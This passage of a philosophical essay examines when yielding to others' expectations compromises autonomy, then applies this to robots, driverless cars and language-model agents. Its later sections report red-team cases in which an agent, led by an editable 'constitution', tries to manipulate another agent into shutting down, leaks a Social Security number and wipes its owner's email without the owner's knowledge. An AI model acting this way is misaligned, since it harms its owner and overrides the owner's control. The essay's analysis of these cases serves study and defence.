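The strong thesis would restrict her more if Ben's choice depended on hers. Suppose he will probably hear which way she went, so that he is 90 per cent likely to go to the entrance if she does and 20 per cent likely if she goes to the clock tower. Her chance of meeting him is then 90 per cent at the entrance and 80 per cent at the clock tower, so she should choose the entrance. But if she added that Ben was 55 per cent likely to go to the entrance overall, the arithmetic would commit her to a probability for her own choice:

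(0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Someone who accepts the strong thesis must therefore also do without the overall forecast of what Ben will do. Anna loses nothing by this, because she needs only the two conditional figures.

### Letting another person settle the matter

Predicting one's own intentions causes more trouble when two people decide to do something together. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, asks how one person can intend that "we" do something. Intending something means treating it as settled, but surely the other person should settle what he does. Anna could avoid dictating to Ben by predicting that he will also intend that they act together. But his intention will succeed only if she joins in, so to rely on it she has to predict her own intention too. Roth argues that if she is confident she will intend to join in, she has nothing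 left to decide.

The objection is stronger against confident forecasts than against hesitant ones. If Anna thinks she is 70 per cent likely to join Ben, she still has a decision to make. Roth also accepts that people can predict their own intentions, and denies only that they can form an intention by reasoning from such a prediction.

Roth also worries about treating a partner as something to predict. Suppose you would like a friend to join you at a demonstration, but you know he will never get round to going. You suggest lunch and a film nearby, with a gap between them just long enough for the protest, and when you "come across" it together, he joins in as you predicted. You have not forced him to do anything, but Roth doubts that this counts as going to the protest together. The example complicates the objection that openness compromises autonomy, because a person who only predicts others,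 and never lets them settle anything, can fail to respect their autonomy while protecting her own.

Roth's alternative is to act directly on another person's intention. Suppose it is your birthday, I let you choose where we eat, and you decide on an Indian restaurant. If I then treated your decision as a suggestion and decided for myself, you would not have decided where we eat. I should treat your decision like one I made yesterday, which I need not reopen today unless something has changed. Roth points out that people could hardly govern their own lives if they could never rely on their earlier decisions. He thinks that relying on someone else's decision need not compromise autonomy either.

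He names two features that distinguish this from taking orders. First, either person can reopen the decision if the restaurant turns out to be closed, or if the one who decided ignored the other's interests. Second, each person has some authority, so if you choose the restaurant, I may choose how we get there. My consent alone would not be enough, because I could consent simply to obey you. I must also be able to share your reasons for the decision. A driver who turns left because her passenger has studied the route acts on his reasons for that turn even if she doesn't know them all, and she can question him if the road seems to lead the wrong way.

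If Ben merely expects Anna to go to the entrance, he has not yet made a decision of this kind for the two of them. Roth's account fits better if they have an understanding that he picks the meeting place and she can find out what he picked. Anna can then go to the entrance without working out the probabilities again, and she can still change her mind if she sees the police closing it.

#### Authority in the service of one's own reasons

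The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a more formal kind of submission. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. His answer, as Owens summarises it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that you may be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway if you let somebody else decide for you. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this answer against the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy.

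In *The Service Conception*, Kirby identifies three conditions in Raz's theory. The normal justification condition is that the subject would conform better to the reasons she already has by following the authority than by judging for herself. The dependence condition is that the authority's instructions should rest on those reasons. The independence condition restricts authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby asks whether Raz needs a fourth condition, that the subject reliably believes the authority meets the other three. Anna would have good reason to want this condition, since a stranger who only seemed to know the market could send her to the wrong place.

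Coordination is a central case for Raz because an instruction can create the pattern of behavior that makes the instruction worth following. If a law tells drivers to keep left and most of them obey, each has a good reason to keep left that she may not have had before. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) denies that coordination problems show a need for legitimate authority of Raz's kind. The driving example supports this denial, because once a driver expects others to follow the law, she should keep left even if she thinks the legislature had no right to instruct her.

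The limits Raz places on authority are more useful here than his defence of obedience. His first condition is met if Anna would do better by letting Ben's expectation settle where she goes, which she would already consider on prudential grounds. His independence condition adds that some decisions are worth making oneself even at the risk of making them badly. This probably applies to choosing whom to marry, but hardly to choosing where to meet at a market.

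### Choosing to yield

Enoch distinguishes two parts of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments. The two can conflict. If Enoch is on a diet and his son takes his dessert away, the son helps him live as he most wants to but makes the decision for him. Similarly, a person who always does what her partner expects could get much of what she wants from life while leaving him the final say.

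Gauthier's theory of deliberation suggests a reply, although he was not discussing this objection. If Anna adopts a policy of yielding because it will serve her aims, she governs herself by following it, just as she does when she keeps to a diet. She formed the disposition herself, and Ben's expectation only determines a detail that she chose to leave open.

Garnett gives the most serious answer to this reply in *Ghost-Written Lives*. He discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he prefers and moves to another city for his career. Nobody forces her. She is happy and proud to serve him, tends not to form interests of her own, and gives less weight to those she does form. Garnett argues that although she may have chosen this life autonomously, it is less autonomous because her husband determines so many of the choices in it.

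Garnett argues that a deferential person loses autonomy through a relation in which someone else rules her. A person defers in his sense when she treats someone's wishes as weighty reasons for action whatever their content. He distinguishes this from trusting an expert and from ordinary love and care. He rejects the more obvious explanation that her deference is not really hers, because people can identify with almost any values, including deferential ones, and can acquire them through the same upbringing that gives others their values. Mistaken values alone don't explain why she fails to govern herself either.

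Anna's policy at the market only superficially resembles the Deferential Wife's. Anna will go wherever Ben expects, but only as a means to meeting him. If she no longer wanted to meet him, she would disregard his expectation. The Deferential Wife has no such separate aim by which to judge her husband's wishes.

In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), Andrea Westlund argues that extreme, self-abnegating deference undermines a person's responsibility for herself, which is a disposition to hold herself answerable to others. For Westlund, autonomy depends on whether the agent will answer for the motives on which she acts, and she says in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that she was never strongly tempted to explain self-government as rule by a "true" self. By this standard, someone can defer and remain autonomous. If a friend asks Anna why she went where Ben expected,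 she can explain that she wanted to find him, and if the friend points out that the entrance is closed, she can take the criticism seriously. She would not be autonomous if she could only repeat that Ben expected it and felt no need to say more.

Westlund's standard works well for a single decision, but it would also count as autonomous a wife who could thoughtfully defend a life of complete deference. Garnett can accept that she answers for her choice and still point out that she has few decisions left to make. Choosing a policy oneself does not make everything that follows from it self-governed, just as choosing an absolute ruler does not make his subjects free. The Gauthier-style reply therefore succeeds only for a limited policy.

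### A corridor, an evacuation and a partner

Openness seems harmless in some cases and troubling in others. The table compares Ann stepping aside for Bob in a corridor, Anna following a crowd out of a theatre when the fire alarm sounds, and a person who always yields to her partner.

| Case | What she leaves to others | Can she change course? | Does she endorse yielding? | Who yields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
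| Corridor | Which side to pass on | At the next step | She hardly thinks about it | Sometimes she does, sometimes others do |
| Evacuation | Which way to leave | Until the crowd is too dense | Probably, for now | Nearly everyone yields to the crowd |
| Partner | Where to live, whom to see, what to want | With difficulty, after years of habit | Yes, often proudly | Always the same person |

Endorsement is strongest in the case that looks worst, so it cannot be what makes yielding harmless. The other three features matter more, but none settles the question alone.

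Ann wants only to get past in the corridor and is happy with either side, so she would lose very little even if she stepped aside for everyone she met. But who yields can matter a great deal when it depends on rank. In the segregated American South, white people often expected Black pedestrians to make way for them on the pavement. The practice prevented collisions, and each step aside took almost no effort, yet it expressed and maintained one group's power over another. People also enforced it by threat, so it differs from the voluntary deference that Garnett discusses. Still, it shows that we can miss what is wrong with a pattern of deference if we consider only how much each step burdens the person who yields.

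In the theatre, whether Anna should go along with the crowd's expectation depends on what the expectation is about. If everyone on the stairs expects everyone else to move down, Anna should move down, because going against the flow would block them all. If everyone expects everyone else to leave by the main doors, she has no similar reason to comply, because leaving by a side exit would be just as safe and would make the main doors less crowded. In that case, the expectation matters only as evidence about which exit is safe.

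A crowd's choice may reflect less information than it seems to. Suppose the main doors and the side exit are equally likely to be the safe way out, and each person gets a private indication that is right 70 per cent of the time. Anna sees two people choose the main doors, each following their own indication, while hers favours the side exit. Together, the three indications make it 70 per cent likely that the main doors are safe, so she should follow the others. Everyone after her should do the same, whatever their own indication. But the first two people will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and then the whole crowd will follow them to the wrong exit. Economists call this an informational cascade.

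Anna forms her own belief throughout and reasons well, so the epistemic charge doesn't apply to her as an individual. But the crowd still loses the benefit of what most of its members know. She could help by calling out that she sees smoke, which would give the others her evidence as well as her choice. She should also look for an exit sign before entering the packed stairs, because she may not be able to turn back.

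The partner yields on aims as well as means, and how often she gets what she wants may not reflect the effects. Suppose a couple make 100 choices between two options, and each person's preference is independent and equally likely to favour either option. They will agree about 50 times. If she always yields, she gets the option she prefers about 50 times, and if they take turns when they disagree, about 75 times. But if she stops forming her own preferences and wants whatever he wants, she gets what she wants all 100 times. Judged by payoffs alone, this last arrangement would be the best for her, although it leaves the least room for her own judgment.

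"Deference" may be the wrong word for such a case. *The Abnegated Self* treats people who seem to transfer their agency to someone or something outside themselves as going beyond deference. Roth's two conditions help identify the problem. The partner cannot easily reopen decisions, because she has no view of her own from which to question them, and she never settles anything in return. Yielding about meeting places, or in one area of life while her partner yields in another, would not have this effect.

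### When the agents want only to match

Much of the objection doesn't apply to pure coordination problems. If Anna doesn't mind where she meets Ben, she gives up nothing she wants by going where he expects, and she would do equally well by following a coin toss they could both see. Ben gains some influence over where she goes, but he can't use it against her interests.

Openness to another's expectations may be harmless when the two agents' interests don't conflict, but only if the open agent's preferences are her own. If one partner in a couple has learned to want whatever the other wants, they will have no conflicts of interest, and all their choices will look like pure coordination. To find out whether her openness is harmless, one would have to ask what she would have wanted if she had made up her own mind, and after many years there may be no clear answer. The objection that she is in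 her partner's power can therefore still apply even if the two never disagree.

Someone other than Ben could also influence Anna. Enoch imagines a cafeteria owner who knows that a customer keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon, and who moves the bacon away from eye level to make him less likely to choose it. The customer still makes the final choice and keeps to his commitments, but partly because of what the owner arranged. Enoch thinks full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments because they chose to. A stallholder could similarly put up a bright banner to draw separated friends to his stall. If Anna and Ben followed an impulse towards it, as Thalos would permit, they would meet as they wanted to, but the stallholder would have chosen the place. A sign openly labelled "meeting point" would be less troubling, because each could think about it and decide to use it.

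The Kantian charge has little force against two people who share an aim and use each other's expectations to achieve it. The epistemic charge still applies if they also change their beliefs about the world for the sake of agreement, but pure coordination does not require this. The difficulty about self-prediction arises even without a conflict of interest. If Levi and Spohn are right, Anna cannot adopt Ben's forecast of her choice while she is still choosing, though she can take it as evidence of where he is going.

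## Adjusting expectations among artificial agents

The developer of a robot or software agent has to choose how readily it yields to others' expectations, a choice people seldom make about themselves. Driverless cars, robot arms that share a workbench and programs that handle email all face coordination problems, often with machines that somebody else built.

### What changes when the agents are machines

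Anna may adopt a policy of openness and later find that following it no longer serves her. Gauthier and Parfit disagree about what she should then do. A developer can write the policy into a program, which will follow it even when doing so doesn't help. The policy's value also grows with the number of copies of the program. If L is 9 and the policy raises the chance of a match from 98 to 99 per cent, it is worth 0.1 at each meeting but 100,000 over a million meetings, and a bad policy does harm on the same scale.

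A company that builds both machines is in the position of the coach in Sugden's football example. Its engineers can decide what the two machines should do together and program both accordingly, so neither machine needs to predict the other. If two companies build the machines, their engineers face the same circular problem as Anna and Ben, because each company's best design depends on the other's.

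Two copies of a deterministic program will do the same thing if they receive the same inputs. This helps when success requires the same action. If Sally and Joe were copies of one program looking at identical boards, they would press the same colour. Two robots in a corridor will pass each other if each moves to its own right. But when two cars meet in a lane with room for one, one must pull in while the other drives through. Identical cars with identical views will both pull in or both drive on. If they then back off and try again, they will still make the same choice as each other.

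In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite news videos from 2024 of several driverless cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow junctions without signals and in car parks. They attribute the deadlocks to the cars' identical strategies. This is plausible, but the videos cannot show why the software stopped the cars, and two real cars rarely have exactly the same view of the road.

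### Machines with different conventions and beliefs

Machines from different developers have the opposite problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" for failures among agents that share a goal, and they demonstrate it with a driving experiment. One model described road scenes, and two language models chose how to respond to an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one on the American practice of moving right and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this extra training. The experiment shows that training a model to fit in with one population can make it a worse partner for another, but not how often developers would cause this by accident, since the researchers made the two models incompatible on purpose.

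Agents that agree on what is fair may still fail to coordinate. Suppose two companies build assistants that choose a meeting place every day. One of each pair gets 2 at the entrance and 1 at the clock tower, and the other gets the reverse. Both companies decide that it is fair to alternate between the two places. One company's assistants go to the entrance on odd dates and the clock tower on even dates, while the other's do the opposite. Within each company, every pair meets daily and each assistant averages 1.5. Assistants from different companies never meet, although each is following its part of a fair equilibrium.

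Machines can also fail to coordinate because they start with different beliefs about each other. Suppose two automated lorries approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. The first can lock its course so that it cannot stop, but the second cannot tell whether the first has this ability. The second loses 4 if it gives way. If it keeps going, it loses 10 if the first has locked its course and nothing if the first stops. It should therefore give way if it estimates the chance of a lock to be above 0.4. The first gains from locking its course only if the second will give way.

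Suppose the first lorry's developer put the chance at 0.6, the second's put it at 0.3, and each lorry assumes the other uses the same figure it does. The first locks its course, the second keeps going, and they crash. Sharing either figure, even an inaccurate one, would have prevented the crash, because with 0.6 the second would have given way, and with 0.3 the first would not have locked its course.

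This gives the developers a practical reason to agree on a figure. They would do better to agree beforehand on a method for calculating it from data that both lorries can see. If the lorries instead exchanged their figures at the bridge and averaged them, the second could report a low figure to discourage the first from locking its course.

Such failures may not appear until AI systems interact. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test these systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and call for tests of how they behave together.

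### Earlier ways of dealing with an unknown partner

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed recursive modelling, which lets a machine replicate its partner's reasoning in the way Lewis described. The machine holds tables of its own payoffs, its estimate of its partner's payoffs, its estimate of what its partner believes about it, and so on. At the level where it has no more information, it treats the options as equally likely, then works back up to its own choice. This leads it to choose High in Hi-Lo, but in the plain matching game the options are still tied when it reaches its own choice.

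Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a different method, other-play, in 2020. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that practises with a copy of itself can settle on any of the nine better levers, so two programs trained separately would match only about one time in nine. Other-play randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during practice, so the program cannot rely on their labels and learns to pull the tenth lever, which guarantees 0.9 points with any partner trained the same way. It finds the unique option much as Schelling's acquaintances did, but both developers have to use the method and recognise the same levers as interchangeable.

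Many developers avoid the problem by training machines together and then letting them act separately. Qi and colleagues object that this settles the outcome during training, so it offers little help with a partner trained elsewhere. Other common designs assign roles or priorities in advance, which works only if both machines have matching assignments, since two machines that are each instructed to go first will block each other.

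### Letting each machine's inclination respond to the other's

Qi and colleagues let the machines settle their roles while they interact. In their simplest example, two robots stand in the middle of a room with a charging bay at each end, and each bay holds one robot. The method has five steps:

1. Each robot starts with a list of the combinations that would work, which here are (left, right) and (right, left).
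2. Each robot keeps a number, called its opinion, that is positive when it leans towards the left bay and negative when it leans towards the right.
3. Each robot estimates the other's opinion, if necessary by watching how it moves.
4. Each robot continuously revises its own opinion in response to this estimate.
5. After a fixed interval, each robot goes to the bay that its opinion favours.

If z₁ and z₂ are the two opinions, the first robot's changes at the rate

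−3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

and the second robot uses the same formula with z₁ and z₂ swapped. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and is zero at zero. The first term pulls the robot's opinion back towards neutral, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion.

To see why this separates the robots, let d be the difference between their opinions, z₁ − z₂. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that d changes at the rate −3d + 6 tanh(3d). When d is small, this rate is about 15d, so a tiny difference grows a hundredfold in about 0.3 units of time. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, so the robots go to different bays. If the second robot has already committed to the left bay, its opinion stays at 1 and the first robot's moves to about −1.

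In the same formula, d stays at zero if the two opinions are exactly equal and nothing disturbs them, so perfect copies would still choose the same bay. The method needs some small difference between the robots, such as noise in their sensors, which it turns into a difference in roles. Real robots will nearly always have such a difference.

This resembles the deliberation that Skyrms described, in which each player repeatedly adjusts to the other. But Skyrms's players must know each other's starting probabilities and work through the adjustments mentally, whereas the robots can observe each other as they adjust. The method also prevents both robots from always giving way, because any difference in how strongly they lean makes one lean further towards a bay and the other further away. For tasks that require both robots to make the same choice, the designer reverses a sign so that their opinions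 move towards each other.

Qi and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, two robot arms on opposite sides of a table had to carry cubes across it without colliding or blocking each other. The arms succeeded in all 20 trials with the method and in 3 of 20 without it. When one arm always had priority, they succeeded in 11 of 20, because the second arm kept waiting whenever something delayed the first.

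Another simulation used two cars in a narrow passage where one had to pull in. Some cars always followed solution A, in which a particular car gives way, and some always followed solution B, in which the other car does. Others gave priority to whichever car was nearer the contested stretch, much like the first-on rule at Sugden's bridge. The table shows the percentage of successes over 100 runs of each pairing.

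| First car | Second car: solution A | Second car: solution B | Second car: priority rule | Second car: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Solution B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two cars that both used the priority rule still failed about a quarter of the time, mostly when they were almost equally near and small errors led them to different answers. The opinion-guided cars never failed, but every partner they met would do its part in one of the two solutions. The method handles only two agents at a time, each choosing between two options. Designers must also decide in advance which combinations are acceptable, and both agents must know these combinations and whether their choices should match or differ. The agents can then adjust only which acceptable solution they adopt.

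An opinion-guided car will also give way every time to a car that insists on going first, as Ben did when he always went where Anna wanted. The position changes when a manufacturer chooses for a whole fleet. Suppose going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1 and a deadlock costs L, while two open cars are equally likely to go first and so average 1.5. If a manufacturer's cars make up a share s of the traffic and always insist, and all other cars are open, its cars average

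2(1 − s) − Ls.

Insisting is then worthwhile only if s is below 1/(4 + 2L), which is one sixth when L is 1 and about 4 per cent when L is 10. A larger manufacturer would lose more from deadlocks between its own cars than it gained from other manufacturers' cars. Unfortunately, it could avoid this loss if its cars recognised each other and insisted only with other manufacturers' cars.

### How language models coordinate

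Language models can respond to a partner without a special equation, because their developers can describe the partner's past moves in the prompt. However, the models don't always coordinate well. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) had three versions of GPT play repeated games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. The models did poorly at games that required coordination. In one, both players wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones, and GPT-4 did badly with a partner that alternated between the two.

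With Anna and Ben's payoffs of 2 and 1, a player who follows the alternation averages 1.5, while a player who always chooses its own favourite matches the other player half the time and averages 1.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the difficulty as a gap between predicting another player's move and acting on that prediction. To address this, Akata and colleagues asked the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This is the least controversial form of openness, because the model only has to treat its expectation about its partner as a reason for its choice. The survey also reports that extra information in a prompt can sway models' play fairly easily. This may help developers improve coordination, but it also lets anyone else who can add text to the prompt influence how the models play.

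*FAIRGAME* (2025) used a similar game and found large differences between models. In the first round, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o tended to choose opposite options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices agreed more often. All improved with repetition. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed.

#### Conventions in a population of models

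*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied whether models can develop a convention without anyone proposing one. Each population had 24 copies of one model. The experimenters repeatedly paired two copies at random and had each choose a "name" from ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a population.

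All four models tested reached a shared name, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also succeeded. Lewis had supposed that a few chance successes could grow into a convention, and the experiment reproduced this process in agents that met only in pairs.

In a version with two names, one model kept its name 99.4 per cent of the time after a first success and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a first failure. If the same two copies met again after a failure, both would nearly always switch, and by the formula for mutual yielding they would match only about 5 per cent of the time. The population avoided this problem because each copy usually met a new partner.

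The populations also favoured particular names when individual copies had no initial preference. Copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often. But a copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time, while a copy with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this moved the whole population towards M. Testing one copy at a time would not have revealed which letter the population would come to favour.

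Once a population had settled on a name, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other one. Depending on the model and the name, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to change its convention. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The 2 per cent figure comes from populations of 48, where one committed agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

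These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well current models coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination among agents with the same goal to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But greater ability may not remove the influence of a stubborn minority. An agent that keeps meeting a few others who will never change has good reason to follow them if its only goal is to match.

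### Manipulation and shared mistakes

A machine that adjusts to others can adjust to the wrong ones. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six language-model agents, each with an owner, and gave them email accounts, a shared chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. Because the study is a collection of cases, it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

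In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent he did not own, to help write a "constitution" for the chat group. Ash stored a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He then added "holidays" with special rules of behaviour. On one of them, agents were supposed to try to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to do this. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked. Other agents rejected cruder attacks, such as fake system messages and commands hidden in pictures. The constitution worked by presenting the researcher's wishes as the group's shared expectations. Ash was open to these expectations in the sense that it treated them as demands.

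#### When agreement adds no evidence

Agents can also mislead each other without an attacker. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. However, they checked it by asking Andy's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim were true. The reply confirmed that the account was Andy's, but an impostor would have said the same, so it gave them no evidence. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support for rejecting the claim.

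If two agents each err 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If they rely on the same faulty check, both may be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the error harder to notice. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such faults. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk, along with errors that spread from one system to the next.

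Yet Doug and Mira also helped each other. A different researcher had asked both to move a file and list the contents of their folders. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged work summaries, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted the warning, adopted a more cautious policy and asked Andy for guidance. Mira responded to Doug's view in both cases, but here Doug had relevant evidence, having received the same sequence of requests and noticed a pattern.

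Doug also had to learn not to assume that Mira was like itself. Its first instructions for downloading research papers worked on its own computer but failed on Mira's, which had no browser and kept triggering the website's checks for robots. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested alternatives, and one of them worked. Doug had initially made the same mistake as a parent who searches for a toddler in places that would attract an adult.

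#### Weighing the two risks

Whether a developer should build in openness depends on how much it improves coordination and how much harm it lets other agents do. Suppose it raises the chance of a match from q to q', but each encounter also carries a probability m of a manipulation that costs M. Openness is worthwhile if

(q' − q)(1 + L) is greater than mM.

If adjusting expectations raises the chance of coordinating from 76 to 100 per cent and L is 9, the benefit is 2.4 per encounter. Manipulations that each caused a loss of 5 would outweigh this benefit only if they happened in more than 48 per cent of encounters. If each caused a loss of 10,000, they would outweigh it if they happened in more than about one encounter in 4,200.

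The possible harm therefore depends on what the other agent can influence. The opinion-guided cars let another car affect only which of two safe solutions they adopt, so a deceitful driver can make them wait but cannot send them into a wall. Ash let a stranger's document affect almost anything it could do. Shapira and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives instructions and other information as the same kind of text and cannot reliably distinguish them. A developer can still reduce the possible harm by limiting what an agent may do in response to others.

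Refusing all influence also causes problems. Two cars committed to opposite solutions failed in every run, and the models trained on different driving conventions blocked emergency vehicles most of the time. Preventing others from influencing a machine replaces one serious risk with another when failure to coordinate could itself be disastrous.

### Whose autonomy is at stake

The four charges against openness concern an agent that governs itself, and it is unclear whether any current machine does. Shapira and colleagues say they do not claim that their agents have inner experience or moral agency. But a machine that acts for someone can reduce that person's self-government, regardless of its own nature.

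Suppose Anna has an assistant that arranges her meetings. She has chosen the aim and left the means to the assistant. It can accept Ben's preferred café without giving up anything she cares about, because she only wants to see him. But if it gives Ben her home address because his assistant expects to receive it, Ben's assistant has made a decision that was Anna's to make, even though her assistant's behaviour could look just as cooperative as it did when it accepted the café.

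The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were bad at this distinction. According to Shapira and colleagues, they lacked a reliable model of whom they served and what they owed to everyone else, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. One refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it by forwarding the whole email that contained it. Another wiped its owner's email system without the owner's knowledge to protect a stranger's secret, which was still recoverable afterwards.

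A person who always defers to her partner may at least endorse the arrangement, but Anna cannot endorse her assistant's deference if she does not know about it. Enoch's distinction applies here because the assistant might promote what she cares about most and still deprive her of the final say. To keep the final say, she would need to decide which matters the assistant may settle with others, find out what it has settled, and be able to reopen those decisions. Roth makes similar demands of people who rely on each other's decisions. The assistant would also have to recognise when a decision was beyond its authority and return it to her, an ability Shapira and colleagues found their agents lacked.

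Making agents harder to influence does not always protect their owner. When an impostor claiming to be Andy offered alternative proofs of identity, Doug and Mira rightly dismissed them all. But if the real Andy had lost his accounts, the same caution would have shut him out and left his agents under a thief's control.

People who own no agent can also lose control. Suppose assistants that arrange meetings for millions of people come to treat eight in the morning as the normal time. Each assistant has a good reason to suggest eight because the others expect it, and a person who wants to start at ten may find nobody available. No one chose the convention, and it may reflect a quirk of the model that runs most of the assistants. If a small committed group can change such conventions, a company that controls a few per cent of the assistants could choose the hour for everyone else.

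### Shared protocols and explicit messages

Machines that can communicate may not need to infer each other's expectations. Hammond and colleagues point out that if agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. The agents still need to know which of them makes the announcement. Two identical robots might both announce that they are taking the left bay, then each defer to the other.

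A protocol, meaning a rule for exchanging and interpreting messages, can settle this. Each robot could send a random six-digit number, and the one with the lower number would choose first. If the numbers matched, which would happen about once in a million attempts, the robots could draw again. This breaks the symmetry as reliably as the opinion formula, and neither robot has to observe how the other moves. It also gives each robot an equal chance of choosing first, so an accommodating robot does not always end up with the worse option.

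Messages have their own weaknesses. Delays and interference can keep them from arriving in time, and some decisions on the road leave no time for an exchange. Agents also have to connect words to actions in the same way. "I'll take the left" is useless if two robots face each other and each means its own left. Messages are also easy to fake, as the email from the false Andy showed. Movement is harder to fake, because a car that slows down to suggest that it will give way has already lost some time.

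A protocol also helps only when both machines use it. Suppose all cars begin with the priority rule, which succeeded 76 per cent of the time in the simulation by Qi and colleagues, and half of them then adopt a perfect protocol. Only a quarter of random encounters will be between two cars that use it, so the overall success rate rises to 82 per cent. If half the cars become opinion-guided instead, three-quarters of encounters will include at least one, and the rate rises to 94 per cent. Becoming opinion-guided therefore brings more of its benefit early, while many cars still use other designs.

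The advantage shrinks as more cars adopt the protocol, and it may disappear when more than two meet. Four cars that reach a junction together can exchange numbers and go in order. Qi and colleagues warn that their opinion formula no longer guarantees that each agent will settle into a different role when there are more than two.
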